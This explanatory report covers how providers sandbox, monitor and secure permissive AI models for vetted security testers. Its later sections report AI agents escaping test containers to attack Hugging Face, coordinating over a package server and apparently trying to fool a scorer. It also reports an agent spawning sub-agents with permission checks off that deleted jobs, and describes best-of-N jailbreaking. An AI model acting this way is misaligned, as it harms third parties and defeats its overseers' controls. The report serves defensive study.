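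Third-party services cause the same difficulty in normal operation. A test order could reach a real payment processor or trigger a real email even though the agent contacted only the shop. The client can't authorise an attack on the processor's systems, and XBOW's *Legal Boundaries of AI Penetration Testing* lists third-party systems among the sources of legal exposure. The firm can use the processor's test mode, if it has one, or exclude checkout from the scope.

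The client is also still at risk, because the rules must allow attacks on the shop. A rate limit reduces the chance of overloading the shop, and blocking some pages protects obvious functions, but a proxy can't always detect when a request would corrupt a database. The client needs a recent backup and someone available to stop the test.

A web proxy can't carry the traffic from all of a tester's tools. Scanning for open ports or connecting directly to a database needs a firewall rule for particular addresses and ports, and the firm can then no longer inspect what the agent sends.

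### When the customer hosts the sandbox

Some customers run the sandbox on their own machines while the model stays with the provider. Under Anthropic's terms for this arrangement, the customer is responsible for network restrictions, the software in the sandbox, key storage and isolation between jobs. Anthropic remains responsible for the parts it runs, such as the queue that sends work to the sandbox.

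Anthropic doesn't inspect the customer's sandbox, so it can't tell whether the firewall rules exist. For Red Team Access, it has only the applicant's word. Anthropic can notice unusual use of a key but can't know whether someone has stolen it. Once the customer revokes a key, the next request that uses it fails.

That key gives access to the work queue for a whole environment, so a firm testing several clients should create a separate workspace and environment for each. Each session can also have its own secret, which the firm should pass only to the sandbox serving that session and never write to a log. In the penetration test, the client specifies which systems the firm may attack, and the firm is responsible for configuring the network to enforce those limits.

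A customer's firewall doesn't control which sites an agent can reach through Anthropic's web search and web fetch tools, because those tools run on Anthropic's servers. A firm that has locked down its own network must also restrict domains in the tools' settings.

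## Monitoring approved users and keeping the records

Monitoring means keeping records of users' requests, searching them and acting on what is found. A firewall can confine a tester's agent to the client's servers, but it can't show that the tester is collecting exploits to sell. The tester's requests might show this, for instance if half the exploits requested are for software the client doesn't use.

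Monitoring approved users involves three jobs. Blocking stops an exchange before the user gets the answer or a tool runs the command. Flagging marks a completed exchange for someone to check. Pattern detection searches the records of many exchanges for misuse that no single exchange reveals. Anthropic similarly separates enforcing its policies in real time from identifying new kinds of misuse.

A blocking classifier has to decide immediately, and a mistaken block interrupts an honest user. A mistaken flag doesn't affect the user unless someone acts on it, so a provider can flag much more than it blocks. But a flag doesn't prevent anything by itself, since a user can copy an exploit in seconds and a reviewer might not open the flag until the next day. A monitor fast enough to halt an agent partway through a task, such as the escape detector built after the incidents of July 2026, is closer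 to a block.

When a provider loosens blocking for approved testers, a dishonest tester who asks for an exploit gets it, and the provider can notice the problem only afterwards. The request itself is weak evidence of misuse, so the provider has to look at its context, such as which systems the user is attacking and what the user asked for the day before.

### What one request can't show

Even a good classifier can't detect some misuse from a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker submits hundreds of slightly reworded versions of the same prompt, hoping one succeeds. If a classifier stops 99.5% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 78% chance of getting at least one through. The classifier's record would still look excellent, but anyone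 who saw the 300 near-identical prompts together would recognise the attack.

Stolen credentials are hard to spot. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that each of a thief's requests looks ordinary on its own. The sign of theft is a change in the account's behaviour, such as when an account that has only analysed malware during office hours starts writing exploits all night.

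An attacker can also divide an attack into smaller tasks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. One of those other agents might have received only a harmless-looking task, such as sorting a list of usernames.

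Sometimes the agent, rather than the user, causes the problem. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that continues after being told to stop. Its next action might be normal in itself, so a monitor can detect the problem only if it also has the earlier instruction.

### From a log entry to a lost account

Suppose a thief has taken over an account at an approved testing firm and is using it to attack a hospital.

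If someone steals an approved user's credential, the provider first needs a log of the thief's prompts and the model's outputs, along with the account, credential and time. For its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days and then deletes them automatically, unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

Software then scores each exchange for signs of misuse. It might give a high score to a command that copies patient records and a low one to a question about the hospital's login page. Google Cloud also turns the logs for its most capable security model into anonymised "shingles", which in text analysis are short, overlapping runs of words. Software can compare these to find nearly identical prompts, which should help against best-of-N attacks.

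Next, the software groups the scores by account. This can show, for example, that the hospital appeared in forty of the firm's sessions this week and in none before. Grouping by account misses an attacker who uses several, so the software also has to link accounts, for example by a shared target. The software can look back only as far as its records go. Anthropic's newer monitoring system analyses a rolling window of traffic, but Help Net Security notes that the company hasn't disclosed the window's length, which affects what an attacker could hide by working slowly. A provider can partly compensate for a short window by keeping the scores longer than the text. Even under zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic keeps the results from its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy.

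A person then reviews the strongest cases. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the retained conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires human review of flags by default. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't support such review, so customers there can join only if Anthropic has exempted them from data retention.

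Finally, the provider decides whether to narrow or withdraw the account's access. Google may first ask the customer to explain, and may suspend or terminate access if the customer doesn't fix the problem or if the abuse is severe or recurring. Asking first works well when the firm is a victim, because a phone call might reveal that nobody there has heard of the hospital, but it also warns a firm that is behind the attack.

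### Why most alerts are false

Serious misuse is presumably rare, so even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms. For example, if 10 of a month's 100,000 sessions are harmful, and the detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag about 10 harmful sessions and 1,000 harmless ones. These numbers are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic.

Suppose 10 of a month's 100,000 sessions are harmful. A detector that catches 9 or 10 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless sessions will raise about 1,000 false alerts. Fewer than 1% of its alerts will be real, so a reviewer will read roughly a hundred honest users' sessions for each harmful one. At ten minutes per alert, the review will take about 170 hours.

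Catching every harmful session would barely raise the share of alerts that are real, because the detector already misses few. Reducing false alarms would raise it much more, to about one in twelve at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

Grouping alerts by account can work even better. Suppose the 100,000 sessions belong to 2,000 accounts with 50 sessions each, and all 10 harmful sessions come from one account. An honest account then gets one false alarm every two months on average. If the provider reviews only accounts with five or more alerts in a month, it will almost certainly catch the attacker and review about one honest account every three or four months.

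That calculation treats false alarms as independent and equally unlikely in every honest session. This is badly wrong for approved penetration testers. Their job is to break into systems, so the same honest people trigger the detector repeatedly. If it flags 30% of their harmless sessions, an honest tester's account averages 15 alerts a month, and nearly everyone reaches the threshold of five. Good vetting further lowers the proportion of real alerts, because it removes some of the criminals while the honest testers continue to set off alarms.

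The provider could configure the detector to ignore exploit writing. This would remove most false alarms, but also much of the evidence against a tester who had turned to crime.

Monitoring is easier when the firm declares its scope of work. If it has recorded that this week's contract covers two addresses belonging to an online shop, the software can check whether the agent's target is on the list instead of judging whether the agent is attacking something. Honest testers will sometimes go out of scope, perhaps because of a typing mistake or a redirect, but this should be rare. The table is based on the assumptions that honest testers go out of scope in 0.1% of sessions and that the check catches 90% of harmful sessions.

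| Assumed case, with 10 harmful sessions in 100,000 | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users, 1% false alarms | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| Ordinary users, 0.1% false alarms | 100 | 9.5 | 8.7% |
| Approved testers, 30% false alarms | 30,000 | 9.5 | 0.03% |
| Approved testers, checked against a declared scope | 100 | 9 | 8.3% |

The check works best for attacks on a named system. A researcher who studies a captured virus or looks for flaws in a widely used program may have no target to declare. A criminal can also declare a false scope, although the declaration would be useful evidence later. The provider usually doesn't have the list of targets. Anthropic, for instance, doesn't ask applicants for the targets of every contract. The testing firm has that information, which is a good reason to involve the firm in reviewing the alerts.

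### Why customers objected to the 30-day rule

Before June 2026, many businesses used Claude under zero data retention, so Anthropic could check each request as it arrived but had no stored conversations from them to compare. On 9 June, it began requiring 30 days' retention for Mythos-class models on every platform that offers them. Nothing changed for people with ordinary consumer accounts, because Anthropic was already keeping their conversations.

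Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that companies generally understood the security reasons for the rule, but many, especially in regulated industries, found the models difficult to use under it. A company that let Anthropic hold its data had to notify its own customers and update contracts. Many companies also have to follow rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, which their own staff have the training and clearance to read but Anthropic's reviewers don't.

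According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, many businesses declined to use Fable 5. So did the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test and didn't want to expose its private questions. Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that the rule could hurt its business if competitors didn't adopt a similar one.

Stored data can also leak, or a court can demand it. In 2025 a court hearing The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said this didn't affect zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers, because it had never stored their data. Security firms have particular reason to worry, because a month of a penetration tester's conversations could reveal unrepaired flaws in several clients' systems.

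Anthropic's general policy allows it to keep flagged content for up to two years, according to the same comparison. If the base-rate example is roughly right, most of that content comes from customers who did nothing wrong.

The case for keeping some records is still strong. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information over that time. The case for keeping records for exactly 30 days is weaker. Anthropic says it needs "a meaningful period", but Help Net Security observes that the company hasn't argued for 30 days in particular.

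### Moving the records to the customer

OpenAI and Anthropic both settled on leaving the records with the customer and letting the provider's software search them.

OpenAI previewed its version, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's guide for buyers, explains how it works. When a safety classifier flags an exchange, or a sampling policy selects one, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's cloud storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete the record sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location. If the customer manages its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone can't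 decrypt the record.

Storing only selected exchanges reduces the amount of sensitive data held, but it could miss parts of a pattern of misuse. Suppose an attacker spreads a job over 40 harmless-looking requests, the classifier refers none of them, and the sampling policy picks 5%. Only about two would be stored. The system therefore depends on a classifier that refers exchanges on fairly slight suspicion.

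Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September. Its automated systems search the customer's recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. The customer can choose to store the data in its own cloud account, control the encryption keys, and have fully automated review with nobody at Anthropic reading the content. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider for any storage.

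Google uses a third arrangement for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). It stores logs in the customer's cloud environment for up to 30 days, but the customer can't encrypt them with its own keys. Google's staff may read flagged prompts if the customer signed up under the standard online terms, but customers with a negotiated Master Agreement are exempt by default.

| Arrangement | Who holds prompts and outputs | Who runs detection | Who reads the alerts |
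|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic; on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the data stays with the cloud provider | Automated systems, mainly Anthropic's | Approved reviewers at Anthropic, by default |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, in its own cloud account | Anthropic's automated systems, or Amazon's or Google's on the services they operate | The customer |
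| Private Safety Processing | The customer; OpenAI is also developing storage on its own servers with customer-controlled keys | OpenAI's automated systems | The customer gets the full alert; OpenAI gets only its category and severity |
| Google's logging for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Google stores it inside the customer's cloud environment | Google's automated systems | Google's staff, unless the customer has a Master Agreement |

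Both new systems are now at least partly in use. OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing to API customers in phases on 22 September. It is for eligible business and API customers, not consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. EFS took longer. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. EFS is still in public beta and doesn't yet support Microsoft's Foundry service. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists it as "EFS ZDR", alongside "legacy" ZDR and an arrangement for health data.

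In the beta, a suspicious pattern produces a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can collect from its storage or feed into the software it already uses to manage alerts. The case contains no prompts or responses, so it can circulate inside a bank without spreading the confidential material that triggered it. A reviewer who wants to know what happened has to look up the conversation.

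These arrangements control which people can read the data, but the provider's software still reads it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that in both systems, the company's software has to unlock a conversation to scan it, wherever the conversation is. When the comparison appeared, neither company had published its criteria for calling something unsafe or an independent audit of its design. A customer that accepts either system is trusting the provider to have built it as described.

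### When the customer reviews its own alerts

The customer is often the better reviewer when an employee goes rogue or an account is stolen. It knows which systems its contracts cover and can ask the tester what happened. It also has a strong reason to investigate, since the victim may be one of its own clients.

Gogia says that zero retention moves the burden of investigation but doesn't remove it. A large bank has a security team on duty all night, but a testing firm with 60 staff may not, so an alert that arrives on Friday evening could wait until Monday. The firm should make sure that testers don't review alerts about their own sessions, because it has no check on a person who can launch attacks, read the resulting alerts and delete the records.

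The system is weakest when the customer itself is malicious. Criminals could set up a testing company, wait a year, hire two certified testers and pass every check, then use their access to attack companies that never hired them. Even if the monitoring detected the attacks, it would send the alerts to the criminals, who could ignore them or study them to learn which behaviour triggers an alert.

OpenAI says it receives a signal too. The signal gives only the type and severity of the activity, but OpenAI can use it to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can appeal and may choose to share the underlying conversations. Deleting the records would be risky for the criminals, because OpenAI's index would still refer to the deleted records.

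That should work against a customer whose activity is plainly outside its approval, such as a law firm that repeatedly triggers severe cyberattack alerts. It works less well for approved penetration testers, because an honest test could trigger alerts of the same category and severity as a real attack. OpenAI would then have to suspend honest firms based on the alert labels alone, or ask each firm for an explanation and believe it. The target's name and the contract would show whether a test was authorized, but both are in the records that OpenAI can't read.

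Anthropic has published less detail about EFS. According to its announcement, flags go directly to the customer, whose own staff "take it from there". Anthropic keeps classifier results under ZDR, and if it also does so for EFS, it would have roughly the same information as OpenAI. Anthropic's real-time classifiers also still block activities that no tier permits.

For most customers in the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic avoids the problem because its own staff can review flagged conversations. The exception is internal work by organisations exempt from data retention. Pogorelec writes that the safeguards for legacy ZDR screen requests individually, so an exempt organisation that hasn't yet moved to EFS can have looser blocking and no search for patterns across its requests. Anthropic presumably exempts only companies it has good reason to trust, but it then relies almost entirely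 on its original choice of customer.

EFS would restore pattern detection, but the customer would still be the one reading the alerts. A provider could partly address this by requiring approved testers to let an independent reviewer, cleared to see confidential material, read a random sample of severe alerts. The reviewer could check each target against the contract and report only whether they matched. A front company could forge a contract, but it would have to do so for every sampled alert, and the reviewer could call the supposed client.

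### What the customer's security software can't see

A customer that reviews alerts needs its own records of what the agent did, but the sandbox can make them harder to collect. Companies commonly install endpoint security software on staff computers to monitor which programs start, which files they open and where they connect. This software relies mostly on the computer's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so programs inside it don't appear in the host's list of running programs. The security software normally detects only the virtual machine itself, as a single program using the processor and sending traffic.

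The customer therefore gets stronger isolation but loses some visibility. Endpoint software has a fair chance of detecting an agent that starts searching for passwords in a process sandbox, but if the agent does this inside a virtual machine, the software may detect nothing until the agent changes a shared folder or contacts a suspicious address. Claude Cowork's virtual machine creates this problem on ordinary office computers.

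The customer can also install security software inside the virtual machine, but this slows the start-up of a machine that may exist for only a few minutes, and an agent that takes over the machine could switch the software off. Records made outside the machine, by the agent loop and the network proxy, are harder to tamper with, but they don't show everything a command did. If the virtual machine keeps its own logs, it has to send them elsewhere as it works, because they are destroyed with the machine after the job.

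## Where the model is hosted and how its weights are protected

Monitoring works only while requests pass through machines that the provider or an honest customer controls. Someone who copies a model's weights can run it elsewhere, without the identity checks, network rules, classifiers or logs. Closing the thief's account doesn't stop the copy from running. The thief still needs enough specialised chips to run a large model, which probably rules out most amateurs but not a government.

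Stolen access is much easier to undo than stolen weights. In April 2026 a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key for Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For about two weeks the key gave access to Mythos Preview, which was running without its blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off their access by cancelling a key.

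The public model's weights need as much protection as the restricted model's, because they may be the same weights. A thief who copied Fable 5, the public model, would also have Mythos 5, the restricted one. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, argues that companies should guard helpful-only models and permissive variants more closely than their public models. This extra protection achieves little if the public weights are easier to steal, although stealing a helpful-only model would save the thief some retraining.

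A rival can also copy some of a model's skill without its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and makes the other model better at high-risk work such as hacking. One defence is to have a smaller model paraphrase what Claude writes between tool calls. During the period the report covers, which ended in July, Anthropic did this only for Fable 5, so vetted users of Mythos 5 presumably still received the original text.

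### Four places to run a model

The table compares the main hosting arrangements. The entries for classified networks and delivered weights are inferred from how such systems work, because none of the OpenAI or Anthropic tiers for security work includes delivery of the weights.

| Arrangement | Who can see prompts | Who can change safeguards | Who can revoke access | What theft would require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
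| Provider's API | The provider, within its retention terms | The provider | The provider | A way into the provider's systems or data centres, or an insider |
| Cloud partner's platform | The cloud company's systems, and the developer where the terms allow | The developer, though the partner runs the machines | The developer or the cloud company | A way into either company, or an insider at either |
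| Dedicated government environment | The agency; the developer may see only metadata | The developer, but on an isolated classified network only with the agency's help | The same | A way into the government environment, or an insider there |
| Weights delivered to the customer | The customer | The customer | Nobody, once the customer has a usable copy | Nothing for the customer; for anyone else, a way into the customer's systems |

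The first two arrangements overlap, because a developer may run its own API in a cloud company's data centres. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that corporate espionage teams at Amazon and Google could extract Claude's weights without much difficulty, though at great risk to their businesses and reputations. The essay infers this partly from Anthropic recommending protections that data centres didn't usually have. It has no evidence that either company tried. The defence of Anthropic is that its controls are meant to stop a partner's employees who can touch the machines but have no permission to use the weights. It is plausible that the controls would stop a technician, but harder to believe that they would stop a whole company acting on its executives' orders.

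Claude for Government is an example of dedicated hosting. It runs inside a FedRAMP High boundary, the US government's strictest standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data. Anthropic can't view the conversations, and its service records only metadata about each request. Transcripts stay on the user's computer. An agency can have prompts and answers sent to its own monitoring system, but that setting is off by default, so the only full record may be on the computer of the person being investigated. This arrangement suits confidential office work, but an agency that gave its staff an unrestricted model this way would have to turn on that setting and review the conversations itself.

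The developer would have even less control over a model on a classified network with no outside connection. If the developer found that someone was misusing the model, it couldn't cancel the account remotely and would have to ask the agency to do it. If the developer delivered the weights to the customer, it couldn't even ask for an account to be cancelled. A contract might forbid the customer from retraining the model, but the developer would have no technical way to detect a breach.

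### Limiting who can reach the weights

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts weights, which are a definite thing to protect, with knowledge of how to build a model, which is spread across code, documents and people's heads and may leak in a short conversation. A company can keep weights in a few guarded places, but Lisa Thiergart, who leads work on a security standard for AI laboratories, says in a talk called *Security* that researchers sometimes still keep them on their own hardware and laptops.

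In early April 2026 Anthropic made security a company-wide priority and later moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights. Standing access is always active, so anyone who takes over an account that has it can use it immediately. Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, as a sandbox's allowlist does, and required internal services to verify each other's identity. This prevents a hijacked payroll program, for example, from posing as the server that loads the model.

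Separation of duties means no single person can complete a dangerous operation. Anthropic requires two people to approve access to weights, so a thief with one employee's laptop, or one employee who takes a bribe, can't copy the weights alone. This fails if two people collude or if the second person approves requests without reading them. The blogger's summary also lists controls such as running only approved programs and making administrators of cloud systems log in again every hour. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls it described, so outsiders can't judge how strong those controls are.

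These rules have to cover agents as well as employees. The same summary describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. None of these agents were monitored, and Anthropic noticed only because the jobs had disappeared. It thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. Anthropic has since added blocking controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

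### How long a theft would take

Model weights are much larger than the text a model produces, so a provider can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights without stopping the model from answering. The minimum time needed to steal the weights is their size divided by the permitted outbound rate. The times below assume that the weights take up one terabyte, a size chosen for easy arithmetic.

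| Assumed outbound limit | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabytes a second | 100 seconds |
| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years |

If copying the weights out takes 11.6 days, a security team that is monitoring for it has time to notice, but a 100-second transfer finishes before anyone reads the alert.

If each token (a word or piece of a word) takes four bytes and each active session produces 50 tokens a second, one megabyte a second is enough for 5,000 simultaneous sessions. That might suit a programme for vetted testers but not a chatbot with millions of users. A provider could therefore limit outgoing data much more tightly for a model restricted to vetted users. The limit would protect Mythos less well, because the same weights also have to serve Fable, which has far more users.

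The margin could be much smaller than the table suggests. A thief might shrink the weights to a quarter of their size by storing each number less precisely, which would cut 11.6 days to about three. If ten data centres each hold a copy, the thief could also take a different tenth from each and finish in about seven hours, so the limit has to apply to the total across all sites. But a thief who used the whole allowance would leave no room for customers' answers, and somebody would probably notice, so the thief would have to copy more slowly to avoid that.

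Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, want hardware to enforce the limit on outgoing data, so that it holds even if every other control fails and nobody detects the theft. They suggest saving bandwidth by removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave. Their draft also requires staff to use encrypted physical media to move anything too large for the limit, such as a new set of weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report described a limit enforced by the network, not by hardware. An intruder who controlled the network might be able to raise such a limit. Neither kind of limit stops someone from carrying a disk out of the building, so the draft also has rules for guards, doors and equipment searches.

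### Encryption while the model runs

A provider can encrypt weights on a disk or while they cross a network, but the chips normally have to decrypt them to run the model. An administrator of the machine could then copy them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by using hardware to keep the decrypted data where the rest of the machine can't read it.

The provider first uses hardware attestation to verify that the machine is safe. The machine's chip contains a secret key. When the machine starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with that key. The provider's key server sends the key that decrypts the weights only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches that of an approved program. If a cloud company's administrator had altered the software to save a copy of the weights, the fingerprint would be different and the server wouldn't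 send the key.

Hardware protection for the weights would be most useful on a cloud partner's platform, where the developer doesn't control the machines. But Thiergart and colleagues find that current AI chips don't provide all the protection they want. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on protections in the computer's main processor, so a flaw there could expose the weights. Vendors also don't claim that commercial designs resist physical attacks. And an attacker might leak data by combining several approved operations that are each harmless alone. A research design from 2024 removes the dependence on the main processor, but new hardware features take years to reach products.

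Manufacturers of attested hardware don't promise that it will withstand physical attacks. This matters most when a model is delivered to a customer. The hardware could in principle keep a bank from reading the weights of a model it runs on its own premises, but the bank would have the chips for as long as it liked and could attack them physically.

Attestation also shows which program is running but not who is sending it requests, so an approved server will still answer requests made with a stolen API key.

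### Where the laboratories stand

The usual scale for weight security has five security levels (SL1 to SL5) and comes from a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. They identified 38 kinds of attack and estimated which attackers could carry out each, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a co-author's company. A system at SL1 can stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can stop professionals who put in moderate effort. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hackers, and SL5 could plausibly stop most of their top-priority operations. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues imagine an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

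*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. Thiergart's talk gives a slightly lower estimate, with most laboratories finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and a few starting on SL4. An older essay, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, accepted Google DeepMind's statement that it had reached SL2 and guessed that OpenAI was slightly above that, so the companies have probably improved since then. Apart from DeepMind's statement, these are outside estimates.

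Anthropic's August risk report is more recent and gives the company's own view, though not on RAND's scale. Anthropic aims to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. That aim excludes sophisticated insiders and states that use chains of previously unknown flaws, and Anthropic says no leading developer can stop these attackers yet. This seems to correspond to SL3, with some doubt about insiders. Anthropic also expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as stricter customer checks and defences against distillation close off easier routes. Better vetting could therefore make theft more attractive to the people it keeps out.

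SL5 would conflict with the access programmes, because a tester at an ordinary firm couldn't use a model held on an SL5 network. The draft standard forbids any connection between the protected network and the outside world, and remote offices may connect only if they meet the same standard. Thiergart and colleagues designed the standard mainly for a laboratory whose AI does its research, where internal use is worth more than sales. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit behind the draft, wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

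### The October 2026 intrusion

In an outside test of Anthropic's defences, AI agents from the security startup Cathedral got into some of Anthropic's sales, HR and IT systems in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). They entered through flaws in other companies' software and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic says they didn't reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations.

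The two companies disagree about how much this matters. Anthropic says Cathedral overstated the implications for national security and didn't disclose all its testing, while Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, also reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to a supplier's. If so, that is mildly encouraging about the better-protected systems, but neither company has said that the agents tried to reach the weight store, so it isn't a test of how well the weights are protected.

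Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. A thief limited to one megabyte a second would have copied less than a tenth of a one-terabyte model in that time. But the messages and transcripts are small enough to steal almost at once, and they may contain the know-how that RAND considers hard to isolate. A more patient attacker could also use them to learn which employees approve access to the weights.

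In February and March 2026, a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and by August Anthropic had fixed only some of them.

### Models anyone can download

The weights of an open-weight model can't be stolen, because the developer has already published them. A testing firm can run the model on its own machines and retrain it to remove refusals. Its clients' confidential data then never reaches a provider, and no provider can switch the model off during an incident, as Anthropic did to Mythos 5 in June. The firm can also keep the same version for as long as it wants.

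A firm that hosts the model itself gives up the provider's classifiers and monitoring, and if an employee takes a copy of the weights home, no one can revoke that copy. If the developer later finds a dangerous weakness, it can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it. A firm that rents machines from a cloud company to run the model also has to trust that company with its prompts, unless the firm uses confidential computing.

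Removing refusals doesn't add skill either. The blogger who summarised Anthropic's report thinks GLM 5.3, a downloadable Chinese model, is as capable as Mythos 5, but gives no test results. A firm should try both downloadable and gated models on its own work before choosing. It should also test how a model retrained to remove refusals handles hostile files, since the retraining might make it more likely to follow instructions hidden in the malware it is analysing.

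## What the 2026 incidents with unfiltered models showed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models they were testing had attacked real computer systems. All three ran the tests without blocking classifiers because they wanted to measure what the models could do. The three organizations relied on other controls to contain the models, much as a provider does when it loosens its filters for a vetted user.

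### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working exploit. OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on 21 July and said that the models involved had reduced refusals and no production classifiers. They also lacked the standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release.

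Each agent worked in its own container, which OpenAI meant to keep it off the internet, out of the company's other systems and apart from the other agents. The agents could still install software through a shared internal package server, which could fetch files from outside.

The agents found previously unknown flaws in that server. On 9 July one of them took control of the virtual machine running its container and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it went through the package server instead. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

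Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's security software raised an alarm about agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July, when credentials its agents had collected matched ones stolen from Hugging Face.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. Its technical report dates the first internet access through the package server to 26 May, and an internal team saw some disallowed access around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but underestimated the alert and advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator control of the package server, so they took it offline and rebuilt it with fixes. Testing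 resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

Two outside groups, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined how the agents behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the package server as a message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these 198.

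The agents attacked another company to pass a test. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

### Claude in a partner's test environment

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest happened in April, and Anthropic identified all three on 24 July, the day after it began the review. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the break-in.

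The models ran without Anthropic's classifiers and usual misuse monitoring, but unlike helpful-only models, they still had their safety training. Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't stop it from causing harm during a task it treated as legitimate.

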